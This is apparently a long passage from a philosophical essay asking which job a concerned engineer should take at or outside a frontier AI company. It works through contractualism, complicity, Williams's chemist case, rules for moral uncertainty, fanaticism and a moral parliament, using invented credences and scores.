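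Driving can pass this test because most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from being allowed to drive, but AI companies would find it harder to pass. The gamble might benefit most people if Bostrom is right about how long they could live, but someone who doesn't want centuries of life could lose by it. Fairness is another obstacle, because everyone would bear much the same risk while investors and staff might take a far larger share of the gains. To satisfy Hansson, a company would have to show who would benefit as well as how likely it was to kill people.

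### Whether each person could accept the gamble

Contractualism, the engineer's fourth moral view, also gives each person a separate claim. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many people had headaches, because they compare individual complaints instead of adding them up.

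Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante contractualists judge an act by each person's prospects beforehand, while ex post contractualists judge it by how people actually fare. The philosopher Johann Frick illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

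If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, the first vaccine gives each child 8 and the second gives each an expected 9.99, so the ex ante form favours the second. But about 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg by the first, so the ex post form favours the first. Frick prefers the ex ante form because whoever chose the second vaccine could tell every family that it was the best choice for their child.

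Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either kill Zeta, whose box is weak, or fire at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. Both forms require sparing Zeta. In a second version, the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then about 9.6 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.5 if he fires at the others, so the ex ante form favours letting him kill the hostage in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

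The ex post form is hard to reconcile with ordinary life, because almost any common activity eventually kills someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends it as a viable view but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

Extinction would kill everyone together, so the most sharply opposed complaints come from people who would live to see safer AI and people who would die before it arrived. Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence now, at a 20 per cent risk, and launching it years later at no risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live 1,400 more years if the launch succeeds. A healthy child would lose 280 expected years if the launch happened now, while a patient who is about to die would lose 1,120 if it were delayed. If contractualists compare only these losses, the patient's complaint outweighs the child's, even when there are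 billions of such children, and launching now would be right at any risk below 50 per cent. Ex post contractualism doesn't avoid this result, because someone whom a successful launch would have saved will almost certainly die during the delay.

A contractualist can reply that the patient is asking for rescue, while the children are asking others not to endanger them. If a complaint about being killed is more than four times as strong as one about not being saved, the children's complaint outweighs the patient's at a 20 per cent risk. Hansson likewise thinks it matters morally whether people who hope to make a fortune risk their own lives or someone else's.

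Compensation can't do much to justify risking catastrophe by developing AI. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Future generations can't settle the matter for contractualists either, though they often do on the long-run view. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that on both forms of contractualism, efforts to reduce catastrophic risk for the sake of the far future typically rest on extremely weak individual claims. If contractualists can't add these claims together, the case for such efforts is no stronger because there might be 10¹⁶ of them.

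The same refusal to add up harms across people makes the general role look surprisingly easy to justify. Suppose it raised everyone's chance of death by 1 in a million, the risk behind Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths. Giving up a good career might still be a greater loss to the engineer than that risk is to any other person, and everyone else in the industry could make the same argument. Contractualists can answer that they test principles rather than individual acts, and that a principle allowing anyone to take such a job exposes each person to the whole 20 per cent risk. If the safety role lowers the risk, it is easier to defend, because the engineer could tell almost anyone that her work had slightly improved their chances of survival.

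### Contributing to what others do

The engineer would be one of thousands of people working on frontier AI. Philosophers who study complicity ask when someone is responsible for a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together.

In 1945, thousands of Allied airmen bombed Dresden, and hardly any of them made a difference to how much of the city burned. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) holds each of them accountable in some form because each intentionally took part. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that there would be something morally wrong with an airman who was indifferent to what had happened because he personally hadn't changed the number of dead. If Kutz is right, making no difference to the outcome doesn't clear an AI engineer of responsibility.

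Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses two of Kutz's other examples that are closer to the general role. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The other is a researcher with pacifist leanings who develops technology with likely military uses in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz considers both complicit, and argues that the researcher's work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Someone who made frontier models cheaper to run but claimed to have nothing to do with superintelligence would be in a similar position.

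Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves without any discomfort. She asks whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation. The engineer can apply this test to the safety role. If managers sometimes held back a model because of her findings, she could coherently say she was there to reduce the danger. The claim would be much less convincing if her team could only fix problems that stood in the way of a release.

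Others think complicity requires a causal contribution, or at least a potential one. The legal philosopher John Gardner says that accomplices make their difference through the people they help. Lepora and Goodin developed their account in *On Complicity and Compromise* with aid workers in war zones in mind. In their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they say that people who carry out a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it, while an accomplice makes a secondary contribution, which can be more or less serious.

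Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A participant's responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily and knows both that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but scores zero for responsibility, so he bears no blame. A participant's contribution depends partly on how essential her help is, how close it is to the harm, whether she can reverse it and whether she helped make the plan.

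Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the engineer's responsibility and the badness of the wrong are both 1. Her contribution is 0.1 in either role, but she shares the company's purpose to a degree of 0.5 in the general role and 0 in the safety role. Her blame is then 0.6 in the general role and 0.1 in the safety role. These scores are invented, but they show how much the formula can depend on shared purpose. The second half of the formula also leaves out badness, so sharing a murderer's purpose would add no more blame than sharing a shoplifter's, unless the score for shared purpose already allows for the difference.

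The companies don't aim to kill anyone, so the purpose in question is presumably to build superintelligence despite the danger. Job title is only a rough guide to who shares that purpose, since some safety researchers do and some people in general roles may not.

On this account, blame also depends on knowledge. An engineer who puts the risk at 20 per cent is more to blame than a colleague who does identical work but sincerely believes the danger is negligible, although someone who avoids finding out about the risk shouldn't escape blame so easily. An awkward consequence is that the people most worried about AI have the strongest duty not to work on it, which leaves the work to people who aren't worried.

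### George the chemist

Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and no job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a post researching chemical weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a rival who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. Williams uses the case to criticise utilitarians, who have to say that George should obviously accept.

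In a companion case, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself. If he refuses, Pedro will shoot them all. Williams thinks even someone who concluded that Jim should shoot might doubt that this was *obviously* right. Utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. Williams connects this idea with integrity, which here means roughly acting from one's own deepest commitments. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example of a father committed to caring for his own son, even though other children may need more help.

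A consequentialist would reply that George's refusal is self-indulgent squeamishness. He would avoid taking part himself, but his rival would develop the weapons faster, and other people might die as a result. Williams answers that this charge adds no new consideration. Anyone who makes it is only asking George to look at his feelings from a utilitarian point of view, which is the view in dispute.

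A utilitarian might instead try to justify refusal by counting the distress George would feel in the job. Williams thinks this fails as well, because by utilitarian standards the distress is irrational if taking the job is right. Counting irrational feelings could also justify terrible acts, such as driving out a harmless minority to relieve the discomfort of a majority that loathes it.

The charge of squeamishness seems fair if George's only reason is that he would feel bad, but it fails if he would feel bad because he believes he ought not to make weapons. A consequentialist then has to show that the belief is false. The stakes matter to that argument, because a special responsibility for one's own acts looks less compelling when acting on it would lead to a great many deaths.

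The engineer would be in almost exactly George's position if she took the general role to do it less zealously than a rival. The safety role is more like designing leak alarms for George's laboratory. Her refusal might also have wider effects than his. Williams dismisses the idea that George would set a precedent, because his choice isn't public enough, but refusals and resignations by AI staff sometimes attract a lot of attention.

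Integrity can also count in favour of joining. Someone who has spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might betray her deepest commitment by turning down the job where she could do most to prevent it. Accepting the job might betray her commitment instead if she had spent those years arguing that nobody should help a company build superintelligence.

### Reducing a wrong from inside

Taken literally, the fourth premise forbids too much. It would forbid selling electricity to AI companies or paying for their products, since suppliers and customers knowingly help them. It would also forbid the engineer in the outside role from publishing a safety method that she knew would let these companies build stronger models. The premise is more plausible if it means that contributing to a wrong counts heavily against an act but can sometimes be outweighed.

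Lepora and Goodin hold that supplying a warlord contributes to his wrongs but may be right if people would otherwise starve. They would still call it a lesser evil, and they deny that good intentions make it innocent. The review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, notes that critics regularly accuse aid organisations of prolonging wars and lending legitimacy to vicious regimes. AI safety researchers face similar accusations.

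So working to reduce a wrong from inside can still be a way of taking part in it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Complicity and Moral Accountability* distinguishes being justified in taking part from merely having an excuse, and the engineer needs to know whether she would be justified. Financial pressure might excuse her for accepting the job, but it wouldn't show that she ought to accept it.

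Taking part is easier to justify if her work protects people whether or not the company succeeds. A researcher who discovers that a model deceives its users, and who is free to warn the public, helps people even if the company then abandons the model, whereas one who stops a model from giving embarrassing answers may mainly make it easier to sell. Taking part is harder to justify if she could do as much good in the outside role, because a lesser evil is hard to defend when an equally effective option involves less wrongdoing.

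The comparison with aid work is imperfect. Starving people can usually be presumed to want the food, even if a warlord takes some of it, but a worried engineer can't assume that everyone at risk from AI would want her on the safety team. Some might, given that they can't stop the company themselves, but others might want her to spend her time trying to stop it.

Defending the safety role as the lesser evil also requires the estimates that the duty view seemed to avoid. At a 20 per cent risk, the role could lower or raise the probability of catastrophe, depending on how much her research achieved. If it raised the probability, she would be contributing to a wrong without reducing it, and this defence would fail. The general role is even harder to defend, because any reduction in danger would have to come from work meant mainly to help the company build and sell more powerful AI.

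## Combining moral views by favourite theory or by expected value

The engineer's four moral views favour different jobs. The long-run view favours the safety role if that role lowers the risk, the present-people view perhaps favours the general role, and the duty view and contractualism favour the outside role. She probably won't find out which view is correct before the offer expires, so she needs a way to choose without knowing. Some philosophers, though, think that doubt about morality shouldn't affect her choice at all.

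### Whether moral doubt should count

Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who claims that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Bob is 90 per cent sure the speaker is mistaken, but if the supposed wrong is grave enough, even a 10 per cent chance of committing it might seem a good reason to break his promise. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, thinks he should teach her anyway. Bob knows that women are not inherently worse drivers, and Sue could rightly resent him for treating her worse than her brother.

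Harman's main argument starts from the premise that people deserve blame for an act only if they should not have done it, given everything they believed at the time. If moral beliefs help to determine how someone should act, then a person who is certain of a vicious moral view acts as he should when he follows it, and does not deserve blame. Harman thinks he does deserve blame, so she concludes that moral beliefs usually make no difference to what people should do. What they should do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is true.

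If Harman is right, the engineer's decision should depend on her 20 per cent risk estimate but not on her credence in the duty view. If the duty view is true, she should follow it even if she doubts it.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. Someone who has examined all the evidence and arguments and still can't tell what is right has an excuse that a fanatic lacks. Sepielli, in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, answers Harman by appealing to the credences a person ought to have, which may differ from his actual ones. If Bob has no good reason to take the speaker seriously, he should give the speaker's view almost no weight.

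Brian Weatherson objects that acting on moral doubt is a kind of fetishism. He argues that a good person cares about keeping promises and relieving suffering, not about rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues think a good person cares about both. They also point out that Weatherson allows someone to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. By the same reasoning, the engineer could refuse the job because taking it might be reckless with strangers' lives, or take it because refusing might abandon people she could have protected, without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

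Weatherson also sees a regress. If the engineer is unsure which moral view is correct, she may also be unsure how to handle that doubt, then how to handle her doubt about handling it, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that anyone is uncertain at every level, since it is hard even to work out what the fourth level means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports a more technical reply by Philip Trammell, who showed that under moderately strong assumptions, rival methods eventually agree on a ranking as one goes up the levels.

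Harman may be right about blame, but the engineer can't act on the instruction to follow whichever moral view is true. Harman is also arguing against a claim about what people *morally* should do, while MacAskill and colleagues use the standard of what a conscientious person with the engineer's beliefs would rationally choose. Someone could accept everything Harman says about blame and still ask what that person would choose.

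Factual and moral doubt can also be hard to tell apart. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she mustn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know which experiences make something a person. If only factual doubt affected what she should do, she might have to devote a lot of resources to finding out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

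### Three rules

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under moral doubt. Three of them are:

- Favourite theory: follow the moral view in which you have the most credence.
- Favourite option: choose the option most likely to be right, by adding up your credence in all the views that rank it first.
- Expected choiceworthiness: choose the option with the highest average score across moral views, weighted by your credence in each.

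For an option A, the expected choiceworthiness is

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ × CWₙ(A),

where C₁ is the person's credence in the first view, CW₁(A) is the option's choiceworthiness on that view, and so on for all *n* views.

MacAskill and colleagues advise against being nearly certain of any disputed moral view, partly because people tend to be overconfident. Research suggests that people who say they are 98 per cent certain are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The engineer divides her credence among all four views. Every number in the table below is invented. The scores are for a case in which the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the safety role lowers it on balance.

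| Moral view | Credence | General role | Safety role | Outside role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 40% | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Present-people | 15% | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Duty | 30% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Contractualism | 15% | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 15 | 67 | 73 |

Her favourite theory is the long-run view, so by the favourite-theory rule she should take the safety role. Her favourite option is the outside role, because the views that rank it first together have 45 per cent of her credence, compared with 40 per cent for the safety role and 15 per cent for the general role. The outside role also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 0.40 × 70 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 73.

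Averaging the scores lets a large difference on one view outweigh a small difference on another. MacAskill and colleagues argue for this with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. If Susan gives it all to the woman, the woman survives with a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee dies. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee survives with a welfare of 100 and the woman dies. If she splits it, each survives with a welfare of 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a person's or not at all.

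Splitting the vial is certain to be slightly wrong. If the chimpanzee counts for nothing, giving everything to the woman would score 50 to splitting's 49. If the chimpanzee counts fully, giving it everything would score 100 to splitting's 98. But splitting has an expected score of 73.5, against 50 for either alternative. It therefore seems the obvious choice, yet Susan would never choose it if she followed either her favourite theory or her favourite option.

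*Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility* (Barry and Tomlin, 2016) makes a similar objection to the favourite-theory rule. It describes a pregnant woman who is 51 per cent confident that abortion is permissible and 49 per cent confident that it is a serious wrong, akin to murder. Under the rule, she may ignore the 49 per cent. Barry and Tomlin object that people wouldn't ordinarily do something with a 49 per cent chance, or even a 20 per cent chance, of being that wrong.

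Barry and Tomlin also distinguish what is best from what is permissible. If that distinction holds under moral uncertainty, the engineer might be permitted to take either the safety role or the outside role, since the two roles have similar expected scores.

### Splitting a view or an option

Another problem with the favourite-theory rule is that its result depends on how finely someone divides moral views. Suppose the engineer realises that the long-run view has two versions, one in which "everyone who will ever live" includes conscious machines and one in which it includes only people. She finds them equally plausible, so she gives each 20 per cent. Both versions still favour the safety role, and she is as confident as before that the far future matters. But the duty view, at 30 per cent, is now her favourite theory, so under the rule she should take the outside role.

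Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to solve this by treating two views as one only if the person is certain that they will never differ on what she should do. That removes the arbitrariness, but it can leave the favourite theory with very little credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who is almost sure that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but unsure exactly how much more. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 98 per cent equally among 98 slightly different versions of the view she believes. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so the favourite-theory rule requires her to follow it even when all 98 versions imply that she shouldn't. Gustafsson has since abandoned that rule because following it can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative on every view the person takes seriously.

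The favourite-option rule gives the same result when the long-run view is split in two, because both versions still count towards the safety role, but its result can change when an option is split. Suppose the outside role is divided into two jobs, campaigning for a treaty and doing independent safety research. If the first is best on the duty view and the second on contractualism, they get 30 and 15 per cent instead of a combined 45, and the safety role wins with 40. The engineer would then join the company only because the outside work was counted as two options.

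A rule inspired by the philosopher Jacob Ross multiplies the credence in each view by the stakes under that view, measured as the gap between the best option and the average one. The person then follows the view with the highest result. In the engineer's table, the duty view gets 0.30 × 60 = 18 and the long-run view gets about 17.3, so she follows the duty view and takes the outside role. But the rule still selects a single view, so it can't recommend splitting Susan's vial.

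### Putting the views on one scale

The expected scores are only as reliable as the scale used to calculate them. The engineer gave each view's best option 100 points and its worst 0, but none of the four views required this scale.

Suppose a point on the long-run view is worth *k* points on the others. The expected score is 40*k* + 27 for the safety role and 28*k* + 45 for the outside role, so the safety role scores higher if *k* is more than 1.5. It also scores higher if *k* is 1 and a point on the duty view is worth less than three-quarters of a point on the other views. Small changes in the exchange rate can therefore reverse the decision, and it isn't clear what could make one exchange rate correct.

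One approach is to find common ground between views. Someone might be unsure whether only welfare matters or whether beauty matters too, but sure that welfare matters equally either way. She can then use a unit of welfare to compare the two views. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues more generally that the method for comparing moral theories should come from their content, including the claims that justify their value judgments.

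Saving a life today is good on both the long-run view and the present-people view. If the engineer assumes it is equally good on both, she can work out how much more is at stake on the long-run view. In the favourable case considered earlier, the safety role lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 in 10 million. If catastrophe means extinction, the role saves, in expectation, about 320 of the 8 billion people now alive and about 400 million of the 10¹⁶ who might live in the future. The long-run view would then matter far more than the present-people view in her decision. She can't use this method to compare either view with the duty view, because on the duty view a breach of duty isn't equivalent to any number of lives lost.

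A bolder proposal is that all moral views use a single scale of choiceworthiness, so that a score of 10 means the same on every view. But two views could then rank every possible act and gamble identically while one scored everything a thousand times higher. The engineer would have to decide how much credence to give the ordinary duty view and how much to give the magnified one, and it is hard to imagine any evidence that would help her.

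Normalisation avoids the need to find an exchange rate by adjusting the scales so that each view has equal influence before the person applies her credences. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which makes the gap between the best and worst available options the same on every view, as the engineer's table already does.

Range normalisation has the awkward result that an option she would never choose can settle her decision. Suppose the company fills the general role, leaving only the other two. The safety role is now best on the long-run and present-people views and gets 100 points on each, while the outside role falls to 0. The scores are reversed on the duty view and contractualism. The expected scores are then 55 for the safety role and 45 for the outside role, so she should take the safety role, even though neither job has changed. If she applies the rule to one choice after another,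 she can also make a series of decisions that is worse than some alternative series on every view she takes seriously.

Using the range over all possible options would stop the scale from changing whenever a new job is advertised. But classical utilitarianism has no best possible option, because adding more happy people could improve any outcome. Its range is therefore infinite, and no finite adjustment can make it equal to the ranges of the other views.

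Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord propose variance normalisation instead. Variance measures how widely scores are spread around their average, and it can be finite even when the scores have no upper limit. If the engineer equalises the four views' variance over her three jobs, the outside role stays narrowly ahead, because the spread is already almost the same on all four. But the proposal is to equalise variance over all possible options. There are infinitely many, so she must first decide how much weight to give each kind.

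How we count possible acts strongly affects how much influence each view has. Suppose a simple duty view classes every act as either forbidden or permitted. If half of all possible acts are forbidden, the gap between forbidden and permitted is 2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If one in a hundred is forbidden, the gap is about 10 standard deviations, so the duty view has five times as much influence on a choice between a forbidden job and a permitted one. No way of counting possible acts is obviously correct, so the method replaces a doubtful exchange rate with a doubtful way of counting.

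Some moral views may not assign scores to options. A Kantian can say that murder and lying are both wrong without saying that murder is ten times as wrong. The duty view's score of 20 for the safety role is questionable for the same reason. Some philosophers therefore use only the order in which each view ranks the options, much as some voting systems use ranked ballots.

The engineer can still learn something from expected choiceworthiness. The general role's score of 15 is so far behind the others that only a large change in the scales would put it first. But the six-point gap between the safety and outside roles is much too small to rely on.

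### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Giving weight to high stakes can be sensible. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income, and that refusing is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Saving a child's life through charity cost about $3,200 when they wrote. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even to prevent a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning. If so, failing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious as giving unnecessarily if he is wrong. Someone with 10 per cent credence in his conclusion should therefore give. They are much less sure of the intuition for a one-in-a-hundred chance of drowning, so someone with less than 1 per cent credence might reasonably keep the money.

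Fanaticism sets no limit on this kind of trade. For any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain benefit. The same applies to harms.

A tiny credence in a moral view can determine which job has the highest expected score. Suppose the engineer gives 0.1 per cent credence to a view on which replacing humanity with blissful machines would be so good that the general role scores 100,000 and the other jobs score 0. The general role's expected score rises from 15 to about 115, while the outside role's stays at about 73. By expected value, she should then take the general role, which three of her four original views rank last, because of a view she considers almost certainly false.

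Range normalisation prevents this, since no view can give an option more than 100 points, so a view with 0.1 per cent credence can add at most 0.1 points. But the long-run view then has the same influence whether ten billion or 10¹⁶ people might live in the future. Someone who thinks the number of people matters may find this hard to accept.

Tiny probabilities can also dominate within a single view, even when the estimated risk of catastrophe is high. A government that puts the risk at 20 per cent can act on it without being fanatical, because its decision may change that figure substantially. The engineer's decision changes it by about 1 in 25 million in the favourable case. Even if the risk were 90 per cent, the safety role would lower it by only about 1 in 1.1 million, on the same assumptions about the job. On the long-run view, her reason for taking the job is therefore a tiny chance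 of making an enormous difference.

She could ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. The threshold is arbitrary, and it gives different answers depending on how she describes the outcomes. The chance that her work prevents a catastrophe is 1 in 25 million, so under this rule she should ignore it. But the chance that a catastrophe happens is 20 per cent if she stays out of the field and 19.999996 per cent if she takes the safety role. Both are far above the threshold, so she should compare them.

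Small reductions in risk add up, just as small increases do. If 100,000 people could together lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but each ignored their own contribution of one in a million, nobody would act. This seems a strong objection to applying a threshold to AI safety work, which depends on many people who each have a small effect.

The other common remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. This is natural for money, which matters less to people as they get richer. It is harder to justify for lives, since saving a third person seems just as important after saving two others. A limit also produces extreme caution about outcomes close to it. For a large enough group, a given chance of saving everyone would be better than 99 per cent of that chance of saving any larger group, however large.

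Defenders of fanaticism argue for it by comparing two options. One gives a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million. The other is a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a slightly larger benefit to all of them. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but would get more if the gamble succeeded. The gamble is therefore better for everyone, even though it almost certainly helps nobody. Making the group larger can make the chance of success arbitrarily small.

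The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this supports only a weak form of fanaticism, which is compatible with some views that have limits. For example, someone who cares about average welfare could accept this weak form if there is a limit to how well one life can go.

Critics of fanaticism have an equally troubling argument, based on the St Petersburg game. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) describe the game in *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flips. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Every prize the game can pay is finite, so someone who maximises expected money should always prefer another go to whatever she won. Fanatics face similar gambles with moral value. They would sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning something,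 or make a series of choices that was certain to turn out worse than an available alternative.

Neither side has found a position without serious problems. An engineer who wants to avoid relying on fanaticism could ask whether she would still take the job if she limited the long-run view's influence in proportion to her credence in it. According to her table, she would decline, though by a margin of only six points.

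### Prohibitions that nothing may outweigh

Some people hold an absolute form of the duty view, on which no benefit can justify breaking the duty. Seventeenth-century Jansenist theologians went further and held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The engineer couldn't follow that rule, because if only the best option on a view is right, each of her three jobs is wrong on at least two of her four views.

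An absolute prohibition is hard to express as an ordinary score. If breaking it scores minus infinity, any chance of breaking it makes an option's expected score minus infinity. Almost any job has some chance of contributing to a wrong, so almost all the options would tie.

Another method gives each option two scores, one for whether it breaks the prohibition and one for everything else. The second score matters only when options tie on the first. This avoids infinities but is still fanatical. The engineer would have to choose the option least likely to break the prohibition, and her other moral views would matter only in a tie, even if her credence in the absolute duty were one in a million instead of 30 per cent.

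A finite penalty can work if the benefits on the other side have a limit. Suppose saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving lives could then never justify an act that was certain to kill an innocent person, but a risk of killing of up to 10 per cent could be acceptable if enough lives were at stake. This is more plausible than forbidding every risk, but it has the drawbacks of any limit on value.

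An absolute prohibition becomes less secure when someone combines several moral views. If the safety role scores −1,000 instead of 20 on the duty view, its expected choiceworthiness falls from 67 to −239, clearly below the outside role's. But if the engineer counts each expected future life as one point on the long-run view, the 400 million lives at stake easily outweigh that penalty. A finite penalty guarantees that a duty takes priority only if every competing view's scores are limited.

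Instead of calculating expected value, an absolutist might forbid only acts whose probability of breaking the duty exceeds a threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrate a problem with this using two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. Shooting is required if the skier is a deliberate killer but absolutely forbidden if the skier is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being unaware. Shooting either one is allowed, but the chance that at least one is unaware is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, so shooting both seems to be forbidden. A marksman could then be allowed to kill the skiers with two separate bullets but not with a single bullet, which would be strange.

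Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each potential victim faces, instead of the total risk that the act wrongs anyone. On this view the marksman may shoot both skiers, because each faces only a 4 per cent risk of wrongful death. This reply doesn't help with AI, because every project that could cause extinction endangers the same people, so the risks to each person still add up across projects.

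## Combining moral views in a moral parliament

Expected choiceworthiness works only if the engineer can put her four moral views on one scale, and she has no reliable way to do that. Groups of people who disagree about what matters have a similar problem, and they usually solve it by bargaining and voting rather than by putting their members' values on one scale. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates for each moral view bargain and vote on what one person should do.

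### From a metaphor to a procedure

Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom called it "a kind of metaphor" and said that he and Ord didn't think it was exactly correct. He gave the example of someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism, the view that people should look after their own interests, and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. Under the favourite-theory rule, this person would be entirely selfish. In the parliament, the few utilitarian delegates trade their influence on most matters for support on the ones they think most important. The person might then give some income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

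Newberry and Ord (2021) were the first to set out the idea as a formal procedure, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The procedure first gives each view one delegate per percentage point of credence, so the engineer's parliament has 40 delegates for the long-run view, 15 for the present-people view, 30 for the duty view and 15 for contractualism. Delegates vote as individuals, so splitting the long-run view in two makes no difference here, although it changed the verdict of the favourite-theory rule.

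Next she needs a motion, which here is a list of the jobs she could take. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions with more than trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. It could in principle settle every choice in her life in one meeting, but that would be hopelessly complex.

The delegates then negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, add an option to the list, or agree to support a compromise. Finally, each delegate casts one vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

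This rule protects minorities. Under ordinary majority rule, the long-run and present-people delegates could combine their 55 votes to put the engineer in the safety role, which they score at 100 and 80, and ignore the duty delegates, who score it at 20. Under proportional chances voting, the other 45 delegates would still have a 45 per cent chance of getting the outside role, which the present-people delegates score at 0. The majority therefore has a reason to look for an option that the minority would support.

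Newberry and Ord apply the procedure to a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. The theory she finds most probable favours the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because although only 30 of the 100 delegates think it permissible, no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgment about how the bargaining would go, since the example has no scores from which to calculate the result.

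### What the engineer's delegates would agree to

If the engineer's delegates don't bargain, each votes for its favourite job, and the general, safety and outside roles have chances of 15, 40 and 45 per cent. Using her invented scores, this lottery is worth 0.15 × 0 + 0.40 × 100 + 0.45 × 70 = 71.5 points to the long-run delegates.

Suppose someone proposes a conditional safety role, in which she would do safety work at the company under written limits and exit conditions. The table compares this role with the lottery.

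| Moral view | Delegates | Lottery without a deal | Conditional safety role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 40 | 71.5 | 90 |
| Present-people | 15 | 47 | 60 |
| Duty | 30 | 53 | 60 |
| Contractualism | 15 | 69 | 85 |

All four groups do better with the compromise than with the lottery, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it, although it is nobody's favourite job. It also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at about 76 points compared with 73 for the outside role. That lead depends on the common scale that the engineer couldn't justify, but the delegates' agreement doesn't, because each group compares the compromise only with its own score for the lottery. If she multiplied every score on the duty view by a thousand, that view's delegates would still prefer the compromise.

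The present-people delegates have too few seats to get the general role, but the other delegates need their votes to reach a unanimous deal. Bostrom has similarly suggested that the view behind his timing models may be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". A person could accept his calculations about when to launch superintelligence and still give that caucus only 15 of 100 seats.

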